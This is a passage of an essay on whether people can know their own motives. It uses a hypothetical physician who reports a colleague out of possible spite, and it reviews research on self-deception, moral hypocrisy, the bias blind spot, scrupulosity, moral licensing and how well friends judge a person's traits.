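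His standard also doesn't require the motive to have mattered much. He considers requiring that it be an important cause, but he is not fully convinced, since perhaps people can detect only factors that are "causally speaking, pretty minor". Bauer might therefore know that duty played some part in her report without knowing whether she would have sent it without the grudge. But a friend who suspects that the grudge was needed wants to know whether she would have.

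The argument is more useful to someone who confesses. If Bauer recognises that spite was one of her motives, she can know this without knowing her other motives, and no further motive could make it false. She would still not know that she is a vindictive person. Hubacher Haerle thinks that most people have no definite moral character in any case and have a mixture of admirable and blameworthy motives, which is roughly what one would expect from Christian Miller's account of mixed traits.

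Bauer can still find evidence that she did not act out of spite if spite usually leaves traces that she would notice. Cassam's account suggests where to look. Suppose that 20 in 100 physicians who report a colleague act at least partly out of spite, and that 80 per cent of those 20 and 30 per cent of the other 80 notice themselves enjoying the thought of his disgrace. Of the 60 who notice no such thoughts, four acted out of spite, so the chance of spite falls from 20 per cent to about 7. Of the 40 who do notice them, 16 acted out of spite, a chance of 40 per cent. If Bauer never had such a thought, that is clear evidence in her favour, but she should not conclude that she acted out of spite merely because she enjoyed the thought of Schmitt's downfall.

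How much finding nothing counts depends on whether she would have noticed such thoughts. If the spiteful physicians overlook or forget half of these thoughts, 12 of them will find nothing, along with the same 56 others. The chance that a physician who finds nothing acted out of spite is then about 18 per cent, and she has learned almost nothing from her search.

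## How does self-interest affect the verdict on oneself?

When Dr Bauer searches her memory for signs of spite, she would rather not find any. She could falsely acquit herself in two ways. She might find the spite and deny it to her friend, or she might fail to find it because she does not want to.

### Lying and self-deception

Unlike a liar, someone who deceives herself believes what she says, but partly because she wants it to be true, and despite evidence that would convince her otherwise if it concerned anybody else. Alfred Mele's *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) argues that she need not intend to deceive herself, which can seem impossible because she would have to know the truth in order to hide it. A wish can affect which memories come to mind, how long she thinks about them, and how much evidence she demands before she accepts an unwelcome conclusion. Bauer might spend twenty minutes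 on Schmitt's false bills and twenty seconds on the evening she rang her sister to laugh about his suspension, without deciding to mislead herself.

A liar and a self-deceiver would tell a friend the same thing, but the self-deceiver would also write it in her private diary, where the liar can admit the truth. Psychologists have therefore tried to tell the two apart by varying what other people can find out and what a person can easily overlook.

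### Batson's coin

The psychologist Daniel Batson gave people a chance to be unfair in private and then asked how moral they had been. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female students. Each student divided two tasks between herself and another participant. One task could earn raffle tickets for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. She chose alone behind a closed door. She would never meet the other participant, who would not know that anyone had chosen.

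In the first study, 16 of 20 students took the better task, though afterwards only one said that this was the moral thing to do. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie 2015) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant morally right, students who took the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4. So far there is no sign of self-deception, since the students who acted selfishly more or less admitted it.

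Batson then told a new group that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and left each student a coin in a sealed wrapper. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of them got the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. A fair coin gives nine or more wins in ten flips only about 1 per cent of the time, so some students must have flipped, lost and taken the better task anyway. Yet the students who flipped the coin and took the better task rated their choice 7.11 on average, against 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

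Some students might have flipped the coin without deciding what each side meant, then read the result in their own favour. In 1999, Batson and his colleagues tested this in *Moral Hypocrisy* by labelling the sides of the coin so that nobody could mistake the result. The outcome was just as lopsided. In a later version, they used coloured labels that an observer could see through a tiny hole in the paper covering a window. This let them identify the students who had lost the flip and taken the better task anyway. Sie reports that these students rated their choice 5.56, while those who had taken the better task without flipping rated theirs 3.89. *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, by Batson, Thompson and Chen, tested whether the high ratings came only from students who had won the flip honestly, and these results show that they did not.

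If the students could not have misread the coin, they may have avoided comparing their actions with what they thought fair. Batson's team put a mirror in the room because earlier research suggested that people who see themselves are more likely to make that comparison. With the mirror, those who flipped the coin divided the tasks fairly. Among those who did not flip, the share who took the better task fell to 62 per cent.

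When the researchers left out the remark about equal chances, the mirror instead made students more likely to adjust their standards to their behaviour. Four of 14 said the most moral choice was to take the better task themselves, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. Bauer may do the same if she decides what a fair colleague would do only after she has sent the report. Thinking hard about herself would then help her less than having decided beforehand how one ought to treat a colleague under suspicion.

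### Did the cheats fool themselves?

Batson's groups were very small, and nine out of ten was probably an overestimate. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, repeated the test online, with arithmetic tasks that took five or twenty minutes. In two of their three studies, participants could flip a coin of their own. Of the 343 who said they did, 69 per cent reported winning the short task, though only about half should have won it. If nobody lied to get the long task, nearly four in ten of those who lost the flip cheated.

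In the other study, a computer replaced the coin and always assigned the participant the long task. Of the 233 people who saw this result on the screen, 88 per cent did the short task anyway. Dong and colleagues concede that some may have doubted whether the computer had chosen at random. Still, these people can hardly have deceived themselves about which task they had been given.

Dong and colleagues also asked participants how important it was to them to be honest, fair and kind. In the largest study, those who said it was very important were more likely to choose the coin or the long task, but among participants who chose the coin, they were no less likely to cheat than the others. They cheated less only in the computer version, where they may have suspected that someone could trace what they did. Participants' self-reported concern with being moral seems to have affected mainly the conduct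 that others could see.

In *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2014) argued more directly that such people know what they are doing. Their participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who chooses the coin because she can ignore the result has therefore foreseen that she may do so.

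Later experiments also cast doubt on the mirror. Bašić and Quercia (2020), in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who saw live video of their own face reported 4.62 on average, and people who saw a newsreader reported 4.70, a difference well within chance. The average was lower, at 4.34, when people saw another participant watching them, even though that participant could see only the report, not the die. But Falk (2021), in *Facing yourself*, found that people who saw their own face on live video were less willing to give someone a painful electric shock for money. He used a mirror as one of his control conditions, so his result supports the idea behind Batson's mirror more than the mirror itself. The two results may differ because people find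 it easier to overlook a lie about a die than another person's pain.

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found signs of real self-deception in *The duality of virtue* (2008). People who had given themselves the easier of two tasks rated their choice as fairer than observers rated the same choice by a stranger. The difference disappeared when they had to remember a string of digits while judging, which suggests that excusing themselves took effort. This result needs repeating, because the same researchers had reported that people excuse members of their own group in the same way, and *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* did not reproduce their original findings with over 1,200 Americans. It did find some favouritism towards people's own groups.

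Sie objects that it was never clear that Batson's students did wrong by taking the better task. Suppose two people kneel to help a stranger pick up dropped groceries and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground. If one grabs it, she ignores the other's equal claim. But if she had got there first and seen it alone, she would not have to share it with someone who arrived later. The students were in something like the second position until the experimenter mentioned fairness. Sie concludes that people care so much about doing whatever someone has labelled "moral" that they become confused about what they owe others and why they act.

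This is a good defence of the students who left the coin in its wrapper. It works less well for those who flipped it and lost, since someone who owes nobody an equal chance still should not pretend to have given one. Their ratings remain ambiguous, because a student who wants the experimenter to think she flipped fairly has to rate her choice as if she had. There is better evidence that people cheat knowingly than that they deceive themselves about it. But people can know they cheated and still think themselves honest, and they rate their own honesty very highly.

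### How people rate their own morality

Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person. People rated themselves 5.93 for "honest" and the average person 4.44. For "prejudiced" they gave themselves 2.12 and the average person 3.78.

Part of this gap is reasonable. Bauer knows herself better than she knows the average person, so she should keep her ratings of the average person nearer the middle. How much nearer depends on how alike people are. If nearly everyone describes herself as Bauer does, Bauer's ratings of herself are good evidence about others, and she should rate the average person almost as favourably as herself.

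Tappin and McKay measured this likeness by checking how well each person's self-ratings predicted the group's average self-ratings. The average slope was 0.85 for moral traits, 0.73 for traits to do with ability and effort, and 0.52 for sociability. At a slope of 0.85, if Bauer rates herself one point higher for honesty than for fairness, she should expect a difference of 0.85 points in the average person. They then used participants' ratings of the average person to calculate which self-ratings would have been consistent with them, and counted anything more flattering as unjustified.

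They did this with a regression for each participant, but a rougher calculation from their published averages shows the idea. The gap here is the average rating for the five good traits in a group minus the average for the five bad ones.

| Traits | Gap for the average person | Gap that would be justified for oneself | Actual gap for oneself | Unjustified part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 1.0 | 1.0 ÷ 0.85 = 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
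| Ability and effort | 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 0.73 = 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Sociability | 1.4 | 1.4 ÷ 0.52 = 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Tappin and McKay found that virtually all participants inflated their moral qualities beyond what was justified. Almost everyone claims to be honest, so someone who considers herself honest has little reason to rate others lower, and very little of the gap between how people rate their own morality and how they rate other people's is justified. People differ a good deal in how sociable they are, so someone who considers herself warm has little reason to expect the same of others, and nearly all of the gap in sociability is justified. Participants who inflated their moral qualities more did not have higher self-esteem, which counts against the common view that people do this to feel good about themselves.

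The method shows that people's ratings of themselves are inconsistent with their ratings of others, but it cannot show which ratings are wrong. Tappin and McKay interpreted the inconsistency as self-flattery, but the results would be the same if people judged themselves accurately and were too cynical about everyone else.

In *Behind bars but above the bar*, Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014) asked prisoners to compare themselves with the average prisoner and the average member of the community on nine good traits. The prisoners rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine. They also rated themselves more moral, kind, honest, trustworthy and compassionate than the average person outside, and equally law-abiding. Most people can be above average on a trait if a few are far below, but this is unlikely to explain how prisoners rated their kindness and obedience to the law. Sedikides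 and colleagues therefore concluded that the prisoners were flattering themselves.

In *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020) studied how prisoners come to see themselves as better than average. They questioned 85 men in two British prisons, most of whom were serving sentences for sexual offences. The men were not significantly more likely to deny their own guilt, blame or intention than the average prisoner's, and they did not think they had done less harm than he had. But they said their own crimes were less planned, less typical of their usual behaviour and less likely to happen again. They thought they had suffered more hardship than others, but did not blame their crimes on it.

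So these men compared themselves favourably mainly on what the crime showed about them. Some may be right, since a crime can be out of character, but most of them cannot be atypical offenders. Bauer could make the same error. She may admit to her friend that the report was spiteful but add that she is not normally like that. This is often true, but a vindictive person would also like to believe it. If she reads about the prisoners, she may well conclude that this is other people's problem, since people tend to see biases more readily in others than in themselves (the bias blind spot).

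### Vices that escape notice

Aristotle thought that people can miss some of their own faults even without such flattery. In Book VII, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that people don't notice their own vice but do notice their own weakness of will. A weak-willed physician who exaggerates the sums can compare what she did with what she had decided to do. A vicious physician had decided to exaggerate, so by her own standards nothing went wrong. Aristotle compares vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in attacks.

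The vicious physician is aware of her conduct but doesn't see that it was bad. She may remember every detail of her campaign against Schmitt and be proud of it. She might readily tell a friend that people who cross her should be punished, but she would deny being vindictive, because she thinks vindictive people punish those who don't deserve it.

Aristotle gives a different picture in Book IX, chapter 4, where bad people are full of regret and seek company because they remember terrible things when they are alone. The two passages may be about different people, or a person may be miserable about the effects of her vice without recognising that the vice caused them. Either way, the later passage suggests that some vicious people have evidence about themselves and avoid it.

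In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam describes another way for a vice to stay hidden. He calls a vice stealthy if the people who have it find it hard to detect. His main examples are intellectual faults such as closed-mindedness. To discover that she is closed-minded, a person has to seriously consider the evidence that she is, which closed-minded people are bad at doing. The fault therefore keeps her from discovering it even if she has nothing to gain from overlooking it.

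Vindictiveness need not work this way, because wanting revenge on Schmitt doesn't directly prevent Bauer from thinking clearly about herself. It may do so indirectly, if her anger makes each of Schmitt's insults look worse than it was, so her response seems proportionate to her.

A study of narcissism suggests the opposite. In *Development and Validation of the Single Item Narcissism Scale*, Sara Konrath, Brian Meier and Brad Bushman (2014) asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I am a narcissist", defining the word as egotistical, self-focused and vain. In 11 studies with more than 2,000 participants, people who agreed more tended to score higher on longer questionnaires, which never use the word but ask questions such as whether they like being the centre of attention. The researchers suggest that narcissists admit it because they see nothing wrong with it.

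The correlation with the standard questionnaire was moderate, at about 0.4. By the calculation used for envy and redistribution, about 63 of every 100 people above the median on the questionnaire are also above the median on the single question. But someone can be above the median on the single question by answering only 3 out of 7, which is a weak admission. Both measures are self-reports, so someone who hides her vanity on one may hide it on the other.

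These accounts seem to conflict only if all faults have to be alike:

| Fault | What its owner notices | Her likely answer to a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| A temper that she regrets | That she broke her own resolution | Admits it, or lies |
| Vindictiveness that she thinks justified | What she did, but not that it was wrong | Admits the acts and denies the vice |
| Closed-mindedness | Little, because the fault keeps her from weighing the evidence | Denies it sincerely |
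| Narcissism | That she is vain, which she does not much mind | Often admits it |

So the narcissism result gives no reason to expect vindictive people to admit that they are vindictive, unless they are also happy to be called vindictive. Some people are happy to be called that. For example, a man who boasts that he never forgets an insult has more or less admitted that he is vindictive, and his friends can usually believe him.

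### Acting in order to think well of oneself

If Bauer knows that she will later judge herself by what she did, she has a reason to act in ways that will look good to her afterwards. Economists call this self-signalling. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed an influential version of the idea in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011). In their model, a person has some sense of how much she cares about something when she acts, but later she may remember only what she did and have to infer from that what kind of person she is.

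In simple form, she acts if the following sum is positive:

v − c + s × (belief if she acts − belief if she does not)

Here v is how much she cares about the result, c is what the act costs her, and s is how much she wants to think well of herself. "Belief" is the probability she will later assign to being a caring person. If she could always remember exactly why she acted, the two beliefs would be the same and the last term would be zero. The theory therefore applies only because people have poor access to their past motives.

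Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 physicians each discover a fraud. Fifty care about it a great deal (v = 10) and fifty care only a little (v = 2). Reporting it would bring each of them trouble and lost friendships, a loss of 6. If self-image didn't matter to them, the fifty who care a great deal would report, since 10 − 6 is positive, and the other fifty would not, since 2 − 6 is negative. Reporting would then prove that a physician cared a great deal about the fraud.

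Now suppose that thinking of herself as certainly caring, instead of certainly uncaring, is worth 6 to each physician. If reporting were still proof of caring, the uncaring physicians would all want to report too, because 2 − 6 + 6 = 2. But if they all did, a physician who reported would think it only 50 per cent likely that she cared, and the uncaring ones would not report, because 2 − 6 + 6 × 0.5 = −1. Their gains and losses balance when half of them report. Then 50 of the 75 physicians who report really care, so each can be 67 per cent confident that she cares. An uncaring physician now has no reason to prefer either choice, because 2 − 6 + 6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.

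In this version, the physicians are not fooled on average, because each knows that people sometimes report frauds for the sake of their self-image and allows for it. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, who had earlier proposed a similar model, also considered people who do not allow for it and take their own good deeds at face value. In the example, all 100 physicians would then report fraud and conclude that they care deeply about it, and 50 of them would be wrong.

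An experiment in George Quattrone and Amos Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) suggests that people can be closer to this second kind. Thirty-eight students held an arm in painfully cold water, exercised, and then held an arm in the water again. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that people with healthy hearts can stand the cold longer after exercise, and told the others the reverse. Keeping an arm in cold water does not change a person's type of heart, but 27 of the students changed how long they held out in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy one. Only nine admitted that they had tried to.

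People also avoid information that would force them to choose between money and their self-image. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let students choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, the students knew that another person would get $1 if they took $6 and $5 if they took $5, and 74 per cent took $5. In another version, students had to click a button to learn how each choice would affect the other person. Clicking was free, but 44 per cent did not do it.

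Bauer may face a similar choice if she suspects that two of her friends on the ward also bill for treatments they never gave. She could look at their records, but if she found the same fraud, she would have to report them or admit to herself that fraud was not what had bothered her about Schmitt. By not looking, she can go on thinking that she acts against fraud wherever she finds it.

Self-interest can also distort how people later remember what they did. Ryan Carlson, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, had people divide money with a stranger and later recall how much they had given. Those who had given less than they considered fair tended to remember giving more than they had. If Bauer's memory of writing the report has become more flattering in the same way, she could search it honestly and still find no spite.

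### What a denial is worth

Suppose Bauer tells her friend she is not vindictive. The friend can treat this as more evidence and apply Bayes' rule. Of the 220 physicians who reported a colleague the same day without speaking to him first, 40 were vindictive, so the friend starts with an 18 per cent probability that Bauer is vindictive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 per cent of vindictive people and 95 per cent of others deny being vindictive when a friend asks.

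| | Vindictive | Not vindictive | Probability that she is vindictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she answers | 40 | 180 | 18% |
| She denies it | 36 | 171 | 17% |
| She admits it | 4 | 9 | 31% |

Her denial gives the friend almost no evidence, because vindictive people would say nearly the same thing, whether they were lying or deceiving themselves. An admission is stronger evidence, since it is twice as common among vindictive people as among others. But most of those who admit to being vindictive are still wrong, because most of the physicians are not vindictive.

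If Bauer had less to lose by admitting vindictiveness, her denial would be stronger evidence against it. Suppose that half of the vindictive physicians would admit it to a friend who clearly would think no less of them, while the non-vindictive physicians answered as before. Twenty vindictive physicians would then deny it, along with the same 171 others, so a denial would lower the suspicion to about 10 per cent. An admission would raise it to 69 per cent. If Schmitt's lawyer asked instead, nearly everyone would deny it and the lawyer would learn almost nothing.

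Bauer knows whether she is lying, but her friend does not. Suppose that half of the 36 vindictive physicians who deny it are lying, and that the other 18 sincerely believe their denials, as do all 171 physicians who are not vindictive. If Bauer's denial is sincere, she can rule out being one of the liars, and the chance that she is vindictive falls to 18 in 189, or about 10 per cent. But if all 36 have deceived themselves, her sincerity does not lower the chance, and she should suspect herself as much as her friend does, at 17 per cent.

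## Does meaning well make the verdict more accurate?

Dr Bauer's sincerity shows only that she is not lying to her friend. Suppose she also has no wish to be cleared, and would rather learn that she was spiteful than wrongly believe that she was not. One would expect her to judge more accurately than people who deceive themselves, because they go wrong by wanting a particular answer. But this assumes that an honest search would lead her to the truth, and people often look in the wrong place even when they have nothing to hide.

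### Looking inward for bias

In 2002, the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues reported that people think they are less prone than others to common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. This is called the bias blind spot. Vanity may contribute to it, but Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argued in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004) that vanity is not the whole explanation.

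In *The Introspection Illusion*, a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009), Pronin describes how people look at others' actions to judge whether they are biased, but search their own thoughts and feelings to judge themselves. Most biases leave no trace there, and people take finding none as evidence that they were fair. Pronin calls this misplaced trust in introspection the introspection illusion.

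In one experiment, Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave people what was supposedly a test of social intelligence, told them all that they had done badly, and asked how valid the test was. Observers thought that the people who criticised the test most were the most biased (a correlation of 0.48). But the test-takers who criticised it considered themselves about as unbiased as those who praised it (0.17, not reliably different from zero). Half of the observers also heard recordings of the test-takers thinking aloud, but this did not change their opinion. Only three of the 27 test-takers had said anything to suggest that they might be biased.

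Any one critic may have had good reasons for disliking the test. But an earlier study found that people who were told they had done well thought the same test was more valid, so the scores were influencing opinions in general.

A grudge could influence Bauer in the same way. If Schmitt's bills looked like fraud to her, but the same bills from a friend would have looked like carelessness, then her dislike affected how she read the bills before she started thinking about what to do. She could search her memory for hatred and truthfully report that she was thinking only about the fraud.

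Trying hard to be fair can make an agent's verdict on herself less accurate. Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues (2005) asked some students to predict events in their own lives, such as getting a good job, and asked others only to imagine making such predictions. The first group was less willing to admit that they might be biased. Pronin attributes this to their memories of trying to be objective. A well-meaning agent has many accurate memories of this kind, but they don't show whether she succeeded.

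### Is introspection to blame?

The blind spot is well established. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study with nearly a thousand people in the United States and Hong Kong, who rated themselves less biased than others by about one standard deviation. The cause is less certain. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed because participants also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation. The original study had found no such difference. People can easily notice that they procrastinate, so the introspection illusion does not explain why they think others procrastinate more, though self-flattery might. Still, the gap was larger for biases than for shortcomings, as Pronin's account predicts.

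Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, replicated the effect in two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans, but found little support for Pronin's explanation. Participants in the second experiment said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inside anyone's head, even when rating themselves, although the difference was smaller then. How much someone favoured introspection for herself accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the blind spot. This is weak evidence against Pronin too, because it depends on people knowing how they made a judgement, which introspection is supposed to be bad at revealing.

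Mandel and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias, and then rate how biased the average respondent is. A participant who rates others as highly biased may just be agreeing with what she has read, which told her nothing about herself in particular. In support, they report that about three-quarters of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and fewer rated themselves that high. But one would expect this on any theory that says people think others are more biased. The explanation also does not fit the observers in Pronin and Kugler's experiment very well, since they were judging one person by what she had done.

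Mandel and colleagues also measured something close to wanting the true verdict, by asking participants how far they agreed with statements about considering evidence that goes against their beliefs. People who valued such evidence more had slightly larger blind spots (correlations of 0.16 and 0.19). They were less biased than others on only one of the six biases tested, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In the second experiment, they rated themselves much as everyone else did but rated others as more biased, so their larger blind spots don't show that open-mindedness makes people vain. Someone can also say they are open to contrary evidence without wanting it about themselves. But the result gives no sign that people who care about the truth see their own biases better.

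Teaching people about the limits of introspection may help. Pronin and Kugler had students read an article about unconscious influences on behaviour, and these students no longer rated themselves less biased than their classmates. A similar lesson might persuade Bauer that she is as likely as anyone to act on a grudge, but she could not learn from it whether she did so when she reported Schmitt.

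### Convicting oneself on a passing thought

Someone who relies on her feelings can also find herself at fault too easily. Pronin describes an experiment at a selective American university, where students read about a plan to deduct 20 per cent from the admission scores of applicants from the Northeast. The plan was opposed by 91 per cent of the students, and Northeasterners were no more opposed than the rest. But the plan irritated the Northeasterners, and they took their irritation as a sign of bias. The researchers had printed the materials on purple paper. When they mentioned that the colour had annoyed other participants, Northeasterners rated themselves as less biased.

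If irritation had no effect on their opinion, the Northeasterners who blamed it accused themselves falsely. The experiment cannot show that it had no effect, because nearly everyone opposed the plan, which left little room for irritation to increase opposition. Some Northeasterners may also have opposed the plan out of self-interest, while other students opposed it on principle.

False conviction is clearest in scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in which the obsessions or compulsions concern morality or religion. The philosophers Jesse Summers and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discussed it in *Scrupulous agents* (2015) and the book *Clean Hands?* (2019). One case from the book, quoted in a review by Birondo (2020), is a man who worries that cashiers have undercharged him. He takes his receipts home, checks them item by item, and keeps some for months, hoping the urge to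 check will fade.

Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong describe scrupulous people as perfectionists who cannot tolerate uncertainty and who confuse thoughts with actions. Psychologists call this confusion thought-action fusion. In its moral form, a person believes that having a bad thought is nearly as wrong as acting on it. If Bauer were scrupulous and once imagined Schmitt crashing his car, she might feel almost as guilty as if she had cut his brakes. As a perfectionist, she would count any trace of spite as a failure, and since she could never be certain that there was none, she would keep looking for it.

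Patients often try to cancel such thoughts. *Assessment of the Prevalence and Types of Mental Compulsions*, a study of OCD patients in India, found that among those with mental compulsions, 64 per cent of the men and a third of the women countered "bad" thoughts with "good" ones. In another review of *Clean Hands?*, Jennifer Radden objects that thought-action fusion is too loose a category to set scrupulosity apart, since some religions teach that impure thoughts are sins to be confessed. A believer who confesses an envious thought need not be ill, but she might be wrong to conclude that envy explained something she had done.

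Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that scrupulous people are mainly trying to soothe their anxiety, and that this distorts their moral judgement. If so, these people are acting largely in their own interest, even though they would do almost anything to avoid excusing themselves. According to the International OCD Foundation's *Moral Scrupulosity*, some patients declare themselves bad because this at least settles the question. A guilty verdict can therefore be a relief, and someone who wants relief may reach it too soon. Such patients may still have moral concern. The man with the receipts may be anxious and also not want to cheat the shop.

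The foundation recommends a treatment in which patients face what worries them and learn to tolerate the possibility that they are in the wrong. They practise leaving the question "Am I a bad person?" unanswered rather than getting a better answer to it.

Scrupulosity is uncommon. *Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder with a Religious Focus* puts the share of people who ever have any form of OCD at 1 to 3 per cent. The cases in *Clean Hands?* come from people who sought or received help, so they are weak evidence of how often conscientious people wrongly judge themselves to be bad. Taya Cohen and colleagues (2012) reported that people who readily feel guilty about private wrongdoing tend to behave less unethically than others. If these people are also quicker to call themselves bad, such false judgments will be most common among those who least deserve them. The finding is only a hint, though, because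 feeling guilty about an act is different from concluding that one has a vice.

### Why a bad wish proves little

Even a genuine wish to harm someone may have nothing to do with what a person did. Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets (1993) asked two groups of university students whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone, and most students in both groups said they had. Very few of them can have tried it. Bauer may have wished Schmitt ill, but many people who never reported a colleague have had similar wishes.

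Worrying about a thought can also make it more frequent. Eric Rassin and colleagues (1999) connected volunteers to a machine that could supposedly read their minds, and told some of them that thinking of the word "apple" might give another person an electric shock. These volunteers thought of apples more often than those who had heard nothing about shocks. A conscientious physician who dreads spiteful thoughts may therefore have more of them than a careless one, and then count them as evidence against herself.

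To show that the wish was a motive, Bauer would need to connect it to the report. The wish cannot have moved her if it first occurred to her after she sent the report. If she had resented Schmitt for two years and reported him the day after she found the false bills, resentment alone was evidently not enough. It could still have been needed, because she might have ignored the same bills from a colleague she liked. The timing doesn't show whether the resentment was needed, so a well-meaning agent should not conclude that it was just because that would be worse.

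### Does good conduct loosen later conduct?

People with good intentions may also feel that their past conduct entitles them to a lapse, which psychologists call moral licensing. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) found that students who had chosen an outstanding woman for one job were then more willing to say that another job suited a man better.

There are two common explanations. A good deed may give a person moral credit, so that she feels entitled to do something she knows is bad. Or it may serve as a credential that changes how she sees her next act. Only the credential would affect Bauer's verdict. If she had reported a close friend for fraud last year, she might take this as proof that she reports fraud whoever commits it, and never wonder about Schmitt.

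Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies and found that people who had just done something good behaved worse afterward than people who had not, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had done something good would behave worse in about 59 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 if there were no effect. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this with two methods. One reduced the effect to 0.18, and the other to −0.05, which is effectively zero. They suspected that the first estimate was still too high and the second possibly too low.

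Replications have also been discouraging. In a well-known study, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) found that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. Blanken and her colleagues tried three times to reproduce this result and failed each time. Jan Urban and colleagues (2019) also failed three times to reproduce a finding that people cheat more after buying environmentally friendly products.

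A later meta-analysis of 111 experiments, by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, may explain why the results vary. The licensing effect was about 0.6 when someone had observed the participant's good deed, but less than 0.2 when nobody had. If this is right, licensing depends mostly on reputation and should affect Bauer little when she judges herself in private. None of these meta-analyses shows that people misjudge their motives after a good deed, because the experiments mainly measured what people did or preferred next.

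### Which error is more likely?

Meaning well may change how much evidence Bauer requires before she convicts herself, without giving her any better evidence. Imagine 100 physicians who have reported a colleague, 20 of them partly out of spite. Of these 20, eight remember strong ill will, eight remember a passing spiteful thought and four remember nothing of the kind. Of the other 80, four remember strong ill will, 32 a passing thought and 44 nothing. They could apply any of three standards:

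| When they convict themselves (invented figures) | False acquittals | False convictions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| If they remember strong ill will | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| If they remember even a passing thought | 4 | 36 | 40 |

A physician who is afraid of flattering herself may move from the second standard to the third. If all the physicians did so, there would be eight fewer false acquittals but 32 more false convictions. In this example, passing thoughts are equally common in both groups (40 per cent), so they are not evidence of spite. The four spiteful physicians who remember nothing acquit themselves whichever standard they use.

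Most well-meaning people are probably more likely to wrongly acquit themselves when a bad motive has left no feeling they can remember, especially if they tried hard to be fair. They are more likely to wrongly condemn themselves when they vividly remember an ugly thought, demand certainty, or believe that having the thought is nearly as bad as acting on it. The evidence that people wrongly acquit themselves comes from ordinary people but concerns biases more than motives like spite, while the evidence that they wrongly condemn themselves comes mainly from patients.

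Well-meaning people may not judge their own motives more accurately than self-interested people do. Researchers have not sorted people by how much they want the truth and then compared their verdicts with independently known motives. The closest study, by Mandel and colleagues, found that people who claimed to value contrary evidence had slightly larger blind spots. There is better reason to expect that well-meaning and self-interested people differ in what they are willing to find out. A self-interested physician who suspects her friends of fraud has a reason to avoid their records, but Bauer will look at them if she means well.

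## How can one check one's own motives, and do others judge them better?

If Dr Bauer means well, she may also be willing to ask someone else about her motives. Her friend has known her for years and has less to lose from an unflattering answer. But the friend cannot read Bauer's mind, and she likes Bauer, so she may not judge Bauer's motives better than Bauer does.

### Who knows what about a person

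The psychologist Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that whether people judge themselves better than others do depends on two features of the trait being judged. One is how easily other people can observe it. Someone can hide her anxiety, so she should judge it better than her friends do. The other is how evaluative the trait is, meaning how good or bad people think it is to have. Most people badly want to be intelligent, so their friends should judge their intelligence better than they do.

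Vazire tested this on 165 volunteers, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). The volunteers rated themselves on 40 traits, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each volunteer. To find out who was right, Vazire gave the volunteers an IQ test and watched who took charge in a group discussion that had no leader. Each volunteer also gave a two-minute speech, in front of a stern experimenter, about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders later watched films of the speeches for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

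People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but their friends judged their intelligence and creativity more accurately. The people themselves, their friends and strangers all judged talkativeness and assertiveness about equally well.

The friends did better despite a tendency to flatter. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire writes that friends and relatives consistently rate people more favourably than those people rate themselves, but give their highest ratings to the people who do best on the tests. So a friend who overrates everyone she likes may still know which of them is the most intelligent. Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science that self-ratings of intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to reality, because some people rated themselves too high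 and others too low.

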